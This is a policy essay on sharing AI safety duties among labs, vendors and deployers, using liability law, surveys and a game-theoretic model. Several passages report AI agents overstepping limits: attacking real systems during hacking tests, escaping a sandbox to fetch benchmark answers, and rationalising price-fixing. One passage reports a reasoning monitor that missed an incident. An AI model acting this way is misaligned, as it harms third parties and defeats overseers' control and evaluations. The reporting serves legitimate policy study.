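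Advocates of context-sensitive guidance have evidence too. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. The cyber filters on one released product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects more generally to saying that a model "went rogue", because this leaves out the people who set its task and connected it to its tools. Singhal notes that California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a model deceiving its developer but does not mention whoever deployed or configured the model.

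The accidents seem to have required both a bad setup and bad conduct. But precautions around a model may also depend on the model itself. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. An independent safeguard, such as a disconnected network, would not have had this weakness.

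The incidents provide less evidence on whether companies along the whole value chain should share duties. The setting mattered a great deal, but Anthropic and its testing partner controlled it. One could therefore conclude that the rules for labs should cover how they and their contractors run dangerous tests, without placing new duties on a retailer or a hospital.

The findings call for some caution because Anthropic was investigating its own models, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate inquiry. The 80% and 30% figures also come from simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not predict what the models would do on the real internet.

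An open-weight lab would have fewer ways to respond. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train a better successor but cannot add a monitor to copies of K3 that other people already run.

### Agents whose purpose nobody chose

A rule that varies with use works best when somebody chooses the use in advance. A retailer that buys a hiring tool, for example, knows it will screen applicants. Reed and colleagues explain that with an AI agent, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it.

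Suppose the retailer instead gives a general office agent the goal of filling ten vacancies by Friday. The agent might advertise the jobs and invite everyone who applies, or it might rank the applicants and reject most of them. If it ranks them, it has become a hiring tool, though neither the vendor nor the retailer decided that it should. A law that attaches duties to hiring tools might apply only after the agent has started rejecting people. (EU law, which classifies many systems by their intended use, has a version of this problem.)

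Anthropic reports that in a test business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Someone who asks an agent to run a business has not asked it to fix prices, and might not know which warnings or approvals to put in place.

Agents can also change the value chain as they work. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may recruit other AI systems and use outside tools, so new suppliers can join after the firms have agreed who is responsible for what. The agent's behaviour may also drift as it interacts with people and other systems. The retailer's initial risk assessment, even if accurate at the time, could be out of date within days.

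Even so, safety is not mainly a property of the model. After the vending machine lost money in the first experiment, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight, including a second agent as "CEO". According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the system did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was not a controlled experiment, but the system's good result in one office was a poor guide to how it would do in the other.

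Testing a model before release has a similar limit. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added such an exercise, but a lab cannot test every combination of goals, tools and people that an agent will meet, and the agent may create some of those combinations itself.

Rules could instead depend on what an agent has permission to do. A retailer may not know how its agent will fill the vacancies, but it can find out whether the agent can send rejection letters, spend money or change personnel records. It could require a person to approve the letters, and the lab could test how the model behaves with such powers. The rules would still take some account of context, but nobody would have to predict the agent's purpose. The firms would have to know what access they had granted, however, and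 in Anthropic's tests the models had internet access that the instructions said they did not have.

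## Whether firms further down the chain can carry the duties

A retailer that wants to limit what its AI agent can do must first find out what the agent can access, and it will usually have to ask its vendor. Many duties for downstream firms similarly depend on information from someone else, and they may also require access to the model or staff who can interpret test results. Other duties require much less. A retailer can count how many women its hiring tool rejects without knowing how the lab trained the model.

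### How far a firm can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh introduced the term "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). Cen and colleagues summarise it as a firm's limited view of the chain beyond the partners it has contracts with. The retailer in the hiring example knows its vendor but may not know which lab made the model, and the lab has probably never heard of the retailer. If the vendor rents the model through an API, it sees even less, because it cannot inspect the model.

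Barrett and colleagues' profile gives a task to a firm that knows substantially more than the others. This rule is hard to apply because a firm cannot easily tell whether it knows more than a company it has never dealt with. Colorado's new law allows for the same problem by requiring the vendor to describe the tool's training data only as far as the vendor knows.

Firms can see more of the value chain by asking for more information in their contracts, so their limited view is a weaker objection to shared duties than it may first appear. But someone has to want that information, and the firm needs enough bargaining power to get it.

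For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities about responsible AI guidelines, which typically tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought this was outside their power, abilities or responsibility. They built modules that other people would combine into products, and tended to see the harm as a matter for whoever came before or after them in the chain.

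The study is partly out of date, because its interviews with engineers took place before any state laws on frontier models existed. It also had a small sample and recorded how engineers saw their jobs, which may differ from what they could have done if the law had required it. An engineer who says that bias is the customer's problem may still be able to test for it. The interviews are therefore better evidence that voluntary guidance goes unheeded when work is split between firms than that downstream firms cannot follow a binding rule.

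### What the 2026 map adds

Cen and colleagues' map, published in November 2026, shows how many firms can lie beyond the horizon. It contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. To build it, the researchers searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for each model provider they started from, together with words such as "partnership" and "acquisition". A language model then read more than 13,000 documents twice each and extracted the relationships, and the researchers removed unclear relationships and rarely mentioned organisations. Of 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every detail checked, four had sources they could not check, and one had the wrong status.

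Some of the links form chains. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Cen and colleagues, counting only established supply relationships, find 311 links for OpenAI and 852 "two-hop descendants", the organisations downstream of it within two steps. Hugging Face has 140 links but 942 descendants. These figures overstate how widely any one model is distributed, because Google's customers count as descendants of any company that supplies Google, even if Google sells them something unrelated to what that company supplies. Still, the figures suggest that a lab that knew all its direct customers could be unaware of most of the organisations its work reaches.

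The map also shows how much of the recorded activity involves a few companies. The last column below converts a standard concentration measure into the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same value.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of links held by the most connected 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All links between companies** | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
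| **Supply of goods and services** | 1,705 | 79.2% | 40 |
| **Computing and hardware** | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| **Models** | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| **Data** | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

This concentration matters for shared duties because a small vendor is unlikely to get special terms from a supplier with hundreds of other customers. If the lab's standard contract includes little about testing, the vendor can accept it or try one of the few other labs.

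However, the figures measure reported relationships rather than sales. A partnership that the press covers in ten different months counts ten times, and Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months. Starting the search from well-known model providers also makes those providers look more central. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, though they think that figures based on revenue would probably show even more concentration. They conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their three measures support that, but the equivalent number of equal companies also went up, which points the other way. (It may have risen simply because the network grew.)

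Some downstream organisations are strong enough to hire specialists and negotiate contracts. When the researchers ranked organisations by their position in the value chain, buyers such as US federal agencies, the US military, Uber and Salesforce came out furthest downstream. The ranking left out organisations with fewer than 50 links, so it doesn't cover a business like a chain of shoe shops. A duty that depends only on a firm's role would treat Uber and the shoe chain alike, which is a good reason to take size into account as well.

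The map gives an idea of how hard it would be for an outsider to trace a product back to its source. Even after using software to read thousands of documents, the researchers could not see private deals, and about 80% of the monthly links they found appeared in only one document. The map does not show what the firms themselves know about the models they use.

### What developers disclose

A vendor that cannot inspect a model has to rely largely on what the lab publishes or provides under contract. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score fell to 40, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people started using their models.

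The fall is partly due to the new questions and companies added to the index between the two editions. The low average matters more here than the trend. A vendor cannot discover a model's training data by testing its own product, so extra effort by the vendor won't make up for secrecy about that data. IBM's score shows that a company can reveal far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value such information more than the users of an image generator do.

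Developers also disclose little about their agents. The 2025 *AI Agent Index* examined 30 agents and found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. A retailer choosing an office agent would therefore often have to rely mostly on sales material and its own trials.

Both indexes deal mainly with public information. A large customer may get test results under a confidentiality agreement, so the scores are a better guide to what a small firm can find out than to what a bank can. The scores also do not show that downstream firms would use the information if they had it.

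### What 272 experts thought

The largest recent survey of opinion on how to divide responsibility is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts first answered in September 2025, and in October and November they could change their ratings after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

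The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Except when naming their top concerns, experts answered only about risks they said they knew well, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The experts first estimated how bad each risk could become by 2030. If organisations and governments added no further safeguards specific to AI, they on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the global collapse of democracy. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. These numbers are probably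 too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey. The catastrophic category is also broad, since a $100 billion loss is far less terrible than a million deaths.

The experts then rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). The definition of responsibility had three parts:

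1. **Obligation:** how far the group should take the lead in dealing with the risk.
2. **Capability:** how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
3. **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The table applies the results to the hiring example.

| Group | In the hiring example | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose developers** | The lab | Median of 4 to 5 on nearly all risks |
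| **Governance actors** | Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4 to 5 on most risks |
| **Deployers** | The retailer | Moderate to high on many risks |
| **Users** | The retailer's recruiters | At most moderate, though the discussion of the results also says moderate to high on many risks |
| **Affected people** | The applicants | Median of 2 to 3 on most risks |

Users and affected people, whom the experts held least responsible, were the most exposed, with median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all risks.

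The vendor would count as a specialised developer, and its position is less clear. One expert rated both specialised and general-purpose developers as primarily responsible, because they decide a model's design and defaults. Another, writing about toxic content, said that specialised developers choose the training data and are usually the only ones with full technical insight into the model. That is true of a company that trains its own model to read X-rays but not of a vendor that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's language model, and the study's definition covers both. A high rating for specialised developers would therefore be weak evidence of what a vendor using another company's model can do.

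In their comments on discrimination, experts disagreed about who in the chain is responsible. One argued that many developers simply switch on the bias detection in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and trust that it works as advertised, which makes the cloud company highly responsible. Another could not see how to hold a cloud company responsible for anything without giving up on privacy. This expert also thought users should carry more responsibility than general-purpose developers, and compared AI to a knife, which is no longer useful if the maker has to blunt it.

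### What the ratings can and cannot settle

The ratings are fairly good evidence that people who study AI risk for a living, after reading one another's arguments, mostly thought labs should do a great deal. The high ratings covered nearly all 24 risks, so they must have covered many harms that depend on how people use AI. This counts against schemes like BSA's, which leave most of the work on such harms to the deployer. It doesn't mean deployers should do little, because experts didn't have to divide a fixed total among the parties. An expert could give the lab a 5, the regulator a 5 and the retailer a 4.

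The ratings are much less useful for judging whether downstream firms can carry out their duties, because each expert gave one score for obligation, capability and causal influence together. A deployer might get a 3 because it ought to act but lacks the skills, or because it has the skills but did little to cause the problem. The first deployer needs help, while the second may need a legal duty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the three factors, and a follow-up study could easily do so.

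The categories also overlap. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, a deployer puts AI into products or services, including ones it uses internally, while a user relies on AI without significantly modifying it. A retailer that buys a finished hiring tool seems to be both. The overlap matters because the experts generally held users less responsible than deployers.

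Few of the experts are likely to have run an AI tool in a small business. Of the 227 whose employer type the study lists, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 9 at frontier AI companies and 30 at other companies. MIT mentions risk specialists from financial services and other large corporations, but experience at a bank with a risk department is a poor basis for judging what a shop without one can do. The study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the data or the analysis.

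Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, such as how much blame belongs to a distant cause. More data, even from a better sample, would not resolve them. The study also did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost, and a legislator would need to know both before giving a vendor a particular duty.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that primary responsibility should remain with labs and governance actors, and that other firms should add further protection without replacing them. This is sensible, though it goes somewhat beyond their data. They think that for some of the most severe risks, deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale. That is plausible for a model that helps someone make a weapon, but with a hiring tool, the retailer is often the first to see that something has gone wrong.

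### Passing information from contract to contract

If downstream firms mainly lack information, the obvious remedy is to give them more. In a 2026 paper for CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, Schnurr proposes that firms share information with the firms they contract with directly. Some information would be public, some confidential between the firms, and some available only to regulators.

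The approach fits the accountability horizon well, because each firm deals only with companies it already knows. Nobody has to draw a complete map of the chain first, which is fortunate given how much Cen and colleagues' map leaves out. The levels also answer a fair objection from labs, which is that publishing everything could help competitors and criminals. (The EU AI Act already requires model providers to give some information to firms that build on their models.)

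A firm three steps from the lab is a harder test. Suppose the lab supplies its model to a cloud firm, the cloud firm offers it to the vendor, and the vendor sells the hiring tool to the retailer. The lab then discovers that the latest version of its model marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. The lab's knowledge might be divided as follows.

| Information | Level | What the retailer gets |
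|---|---|---|
| **The model marks down career breaks** | Public | The warning, if the retailer knows which model and version its tool uses |
| **Detailed test results** | Confidential | Nothing, unless the contracts above it allow the cloud firm and the vendor to pass the results on |
| **A way for applicants to manipulate the scores** | Regulators only | Nothing directly, so the retailer depends on the regulator to act |

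Even the public warning can fail if the vendor treats its choice of model as a trade secret, because the retailer could read about the flaw and not realise that its own tool has it. Requiring vendors to name the model and version would place little burden on them and make public warnings far more useful.

Confidential information has to pass through three handovers to reach the retailer. If each firm passes on nine warnings out of ten, only about 73% reach the retailer (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each handover takes two weeks, a warning arrives six weeks after the lab had it, and the retailer may have rejected hundreds of applicants by then. Contracts could require firms to forward serious warnings within a few days. But a small vendor may not be able to get such a term from a large cloud company, so the law might have to set a minimum.

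Information also has to travel up the chain. The retailer may be the first to notice that the tool rejects an unusual number of mothers, but its contract is with the vendor, which may prefer not to tell its own supplier that the product is faulty. The lab would learn of the problem sooner if the retailer could report it directly, but the retailer would need to know who the lab is.

With an open-weight model, the chain of contracts may break at the first step because, even if a licence sets conditions, the lab often has no customer to notify. Safety guidance then has to rely almost entirely on the public level, at least until a vendor sells a product built on the model.

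None of this helps a retailer that has nobody to read the documents. A manager hiring for ten vacancies can do little with a 200-page safety report on a language model, but can follow an instruction to have a person review every rejected applicant with a career break. Someone has to turn the report into that instruction, and the vendor is the obvious candidate because it knows both the tool and the customer. This is the most difficult job downstream, and the vendor can do it well only if the lab provides good information.

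## How placing duties on one firm changes what the others do

A vendor that gets good information from the lab still has to decide whether to spend money acting on it. That decision depends on the vendor's own legal duties and also on the lab's, because a firm may do less if it expects another to deal with the problem.

### Finding the firm that can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to list the precautions in advance. BSA and Britain's human rights committee use a version of this idea when they argue that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent harm.

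Placing a duty on one party works best when that party can do everything necessary to prevent the harm. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell examined accidents that two parties can help prevent. If one of them must pay for all the harm regardless of what the other does, the other has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell was writing about injurers and victims, such as drivers and pedestrians, but the same problem can arise between two firms.

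Suppose a biased hiring tool would cost job applicants $100,000 a year, and both the lab and the vendor can reduce that loss.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **The lab** | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| **The vendor** | $15,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| **Both** | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

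If the law has to pick one firm, it should pick the vendor. But making the vendor pay for all the harm gives the lab no reason to spend its $10,000, and the total cost stays at $55,000. If the lab pays for everything instead, the vendor has no reason to take precautions. The best result requires work from both, so identifying one of them as the least-cost avoider is not enough. The retailer may have to take care too, since Reed and colleagues note that users know most about how they will use an AI system.

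One solution is to make each firm pay only if it was careless. If the vendor takes its precaution and the lab doesn't, the lab pays for $40,000 of harm to save $10,000, so it would rather take the precaution. The vendor faces a similar choice. But when both are careful, the applicants bear the remaining $5,000. The court also has to know what each firm should have done, which is difficult when experts still disagree about how to test a model.

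The firms could also solve the problem themselves by making a deal. A vendor that had to pay for all the harm would save $35,000 if the lab took the precaution, so it could offer the lab more than the $10,000 the precaution costs. If such deals were easy to make and check, it would matter much less where the law first placed the duty. But the vendor would have to know what to ask for, have enough bargaining power to get it, and be able to tell whether the lab had done it.

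### A rule that makes the product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study how one firm's duty affects the other's effort. Their game has a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology, which correspond to the lab and the vendor. It proceeds in five steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the lab, the vendor, both or neither.
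2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The lab raises the product's safety from zero to a level of its choice, or walks away.
4. The vendor sees what the lab has done and can raise safety further, or walk away. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms share as agreed.

In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature and revenue rises in proportion to it. If the lab brings safety to *s₀* and the vendor brings it to *s₁*, the payoffs are:

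- **Lab:** δ*rs₁* − *c₀s₀*²
- **Vendor:** (1 − δ)*rs₁* − *c₁*(*s₁* − *s₀*)²

Here δ is the lab's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* determine each firm's costs. Costs rise with the square of effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

If *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, then without regulation the lab invests 0.25, the vendor adds another 0.25 and final safety is 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

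Now suppose the regulator requires the vendor's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the firms were already achieving. The lab can stop investing in safety, because the vendor must bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The rule therefore reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The lab loses 0.005 in revenue as a result but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its payoff rises to 0.245. The vendor's costs almost quadruple and its payoff falls to 0.0049, but that is still better than walking away.

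The table compares this with other rules, keeping the revenue split equal throughout.

| Rule | Lab invests | Vendor adds | Final safety | Lab's payoff | Vendor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No regulation** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| **Vendor must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| **Lab must reach 0.5** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| **Vendor must reach 1** | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
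| **Lab must reach 0.5 and vendor must reach 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both firms get some of the revenue, there is some minimum for the vendor that is below the unregulated level of safety and makes the product less safe. They call this "backfiring". As in the example, if the minimum is only slightly below what the firms already achieve, the lab loses almost no revenue by cutting its effort but noticeably reduces its costs.

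The theorem doesn't imply that the effect is large. With an equal revenue split, the formulas show that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the worst reduces safety by almost a quarter. If the lab received only a tenth of the revenue, the range would shrink to 0.475–0.5, and the largest loss would be about 5%. Backfiring would therefore matter less for a hiring tool whose vendor kept most of the revenue.

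The last row of the table shows the best outcome for the two firms combined. They don't reach it without regulation because neither can trust the other. If the lab invested 0.5 relying on the vendor's promise, the vendor would do better to break the promise and add only 0.25, as in the third row. A rule that binds both firms makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

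In the paper, the firms can also renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces its rule. When the vendor must reach 0.49, the split that maximizes the firms' combined payoff gives the lab 351/400 (about 88%) of the revenue. The lab then invests 0.245, half the total, so it no longer leaves all the work to the vendor. But final safety is still 0.49, and the vendor's payoff falls to zero.

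Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reports that the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in July 2026. The headline is too broad, because a weak rule for the lab alone doesn't backfire in this model, and neither do some rules for the vendor alone. Requiring the vendor to reach 1 (fourth row) raises safety as much as regulating both firms, because the lab has to invest enough to keep the vendor from withdrawing. But the vendor only breaks even under this rule, while the lab earns more than under any other rule in the table. In practice, few vendors would enter such a market.

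### What the model leaves out

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on large suppliers, which may then relax their own checks. Laufer thinks policymakers should ask how a rule for one firm will change what the others do, rather than which single firm is best placed to prevent harm. The article also warns that the model does not evaluate any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

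The model leaves out harm to outsiders, which is an important omission. Its firms invest in safety because safer products earn more, but a rejected job applicant isn't the vendor's customer. If customers paid only a fifth as much for safety, the firms in the example would reach just 0.1 without regulation, and only a minimum between 0.075 and 0.1 would backfire. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest where the market already rewards safety. Where it doesn't, almost any serious requirement would exceed what firms already do, though a strict one would also drive them out of business sooner. The "everyone" who benefits from a rule in the model includes only the two firms.

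The model also treats safety as a single number that everyone can see, and assumes that the vendor can do whatever safety work the lab leaves undone. A vendor probably couldn't correct an AI model's tendency to deceive. If the regulator's test could detect that tendency, the lab would have to deal with it, because otherwise the vendor couldn't comply and neither firm would earn anything. If the test missed it, a product could meet the minimum and still be dangerous.

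Laufer and colleagues also assume that the vendor can never make the product less safe, although they acknowledge in a footnote to a June 2025 version of the paper that fine-tuning can do this, especially with open-weight models. They further assume that firms obey the rules because the penalties are strict. With weak enforcement, the lab would have less reason to rely on the vendor, but the vendor might do less too, so the overall effect could be in either direction.

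Despite these limits, the model is a reason for caution about placing most duties on vendors and deployers. New York City's hiring law resembles the arrangement that can backfire because it regulates only employers. But the law requires an audit rather than a minimum level of safety, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

Proposals that share duties do better in the model, but not all of them work. The June 2025 version finds that rules for both firms can also backfire if they fall mainly on the vendor. In its example with one lab and three specialists in different fields, imposing the same minimum on all three specialists made every product less safe. A regulator could avoid this by setting a different minimum for each industry, which is an argument for context-sensitive rules. But the regulator would need to know how safe each industry's products would be without regulation, and firms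 have little reason to reveal that.

In the model, rules for labs never backfire. The vendor in the example adds 0.25 however much the lab does, partly because the model assumes that each extra unit of safety earns the same revenue. If customers valued each improvement less than the one before, a vendor would cut back somewhat when the lab did more, though with these costs the product would still become safer overall. With an equal split, rules for the lab alone could not raise final safety to 0.94 before the lab withdrew, while rules for both firms could raise it much higher.

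### Europe's revised product liability law

Liability makes a firm pay for injuries, so the firm gains from every injury it prevents. A minimum standard offers no further gain once the firm has met it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products and applies to those that reach the market after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability is strict, so injured people need to prove only that a defective product harmed them. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

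Suppose a vendor uses a lab's model to build an app that controls insulin pumps, and a fault makes the app give a patient too much insulin. The vendor is liable as the app's manufacturer. The lab is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the app defective. A third firm that substantially modifies the app outside the vendor's control and then sells it also counts as a manufacturer.

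The patient can recover the full amount from any liable firm, even if somebody else contributed to the accident. This protects the patient if the vendor is bankrupt, a problem that Colorado's new law may leave unsolved. It also means the lab can't safely assume the vendor will pay.

The lab can defend itself by trying to prove that the fault lay in the app's design or the vendor's instructions, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the lab knew, so avoiding tests shouldn't help.

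The patient may also struggle to prove a defect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts disputes over what "defect" means in complex systems that adapt. Under the directive, courts can order a firm to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. They must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The firm can then try to rebut the presumption.

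Firms also have a reason to keep products safe after the sale. A manufacturer that can still update its software cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if a missing safety update caused it. A lab that hosts its model can clearly supply updates. It is less clear how the rule applies to an open-weight lab, which can't update other people's copies.

The directive's main weakness here is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover the job opportunity that a qualified applicant loses when a biased tool rejects them. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts an altered model would probably not be liable, though a vendor that built the altered model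 into a commercial product still could be.

### Contracts that move the cost

The directive forbids firms to use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person, but a contract can still affect which firm ultimately pays. The lab's terms might require the vendor to reimburse the lab for any claim, or stop the vendor from seeking money from the lab. If the vendor can pay, the patient receives the same compensation, but the lab loses much of its financial reason to prevent the accident. In the hiring example, the lab would again have no reason to spend the $10,000.

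The European Union does little to prevent this. A firm that has compensated the patient can recover money from the other liable firms, but only as national law allows. The directive expressly lets a manufacturer waive that right against a small company that supplied defective software. This makes sense for a start-up that one large claim could bankrupt, but the directive has no matching rule to protect a small vendor from a large lab's terms. Colorado is stricter on discrimination, and its law voids terms that make one firm pay for another's share.

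Such contracts aren't always bad for safety. If the vendor alone chose to let the app change doses without a doctor's approval, it should probably pay for the consequences. In return, the lab could agree to cover defects in the original model. Dividing the cost by cause in this way preserves both firms' incentives, provided they can identify the cause. If the contract also set a level of safety that the lab had to reach, it could do some of what regulation does in Laufer and colleagues' model, where the firms can negotiate only over how to split the revenue.

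Firms can also leave losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan does this when an AI agent causes the loss. The directive wouldn't change that, because it makes the seller of an agent liable for injuries but not for lost money.

The deployer is often the easiest firm to sue because the injured person has dealt with it directly. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper warns that making deployers strictly liable for their agents could discourage the use of agents if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Contracts that push costs downstream could have a similar effect, and the deployer may also be unable to fix the model.

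### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and harm from tests

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people sue under national fault-based laws by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault caused what the AI did. This was closer to making each firm pay for its own carelessness. It might also have helped a rejected job applicant, whose loss the product liability law doesn't cover. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

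Interest revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when a large company's experiments harm other people or businesses. For example, the product liability directive compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face could not claim under it after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

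California is using older and more general laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got around their controls, and says it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

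The case has just begun, and these claims are still allegations. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order on how OpenAI runs its tests would probably have more effect than the penalties. The case may clarify what a lab owes the public during testing, but it won't show how to divide responsibility between a lab and a vendor, because the complaint concerns OpenAI's own experiments.

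The argument reached the full European Parliament on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the development and testing of AI as well as finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such liability could restore some of the lab's incentive to be careful when no vendor or customer is involved.

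Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the directive. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, though parts of it are not yet in force.

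## The EU AI Act as a test of divided duties

Whether firms can follow the AI Act depends partly on how precise its demands are. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose requirements officials settle in advance, from standards, whose requirements a court works out after someone has acted. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because officials have to choose a limit for each kind of road, while a standard takes more work each time it is applied, because drivers have to guess what is reasonable and courts have to decide case by case. Some drivers won't bother to find out what the standard requires, so a vague duty may change behaviour less than a clear one.

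Suppose the EU wants to decide when retraining a hiring tool counts as a major change. A precise rule would cost €2 million to write and €1,000 each time a firm applies it, while a standard would cost €200,000 to write and €10,000 in legal advice each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall once firms have faced the question more than 200 times, so precise rules are better for common situations and standards for rare ones.

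Whether duties should be precise or open-ended is a separate choice from whether they should vary with context. Speed limits, for example, are precise but differ between motorways and school streets. The AI Act and its official guidance set numerical thresholds for training compute but use an open-ended test for when a firm has substantially modified a system.

### Duties on models and duties by use

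One layer of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. Article 53 gives these providers four duties:

- Keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request.
- Give documentation to firms that want to build on the model.
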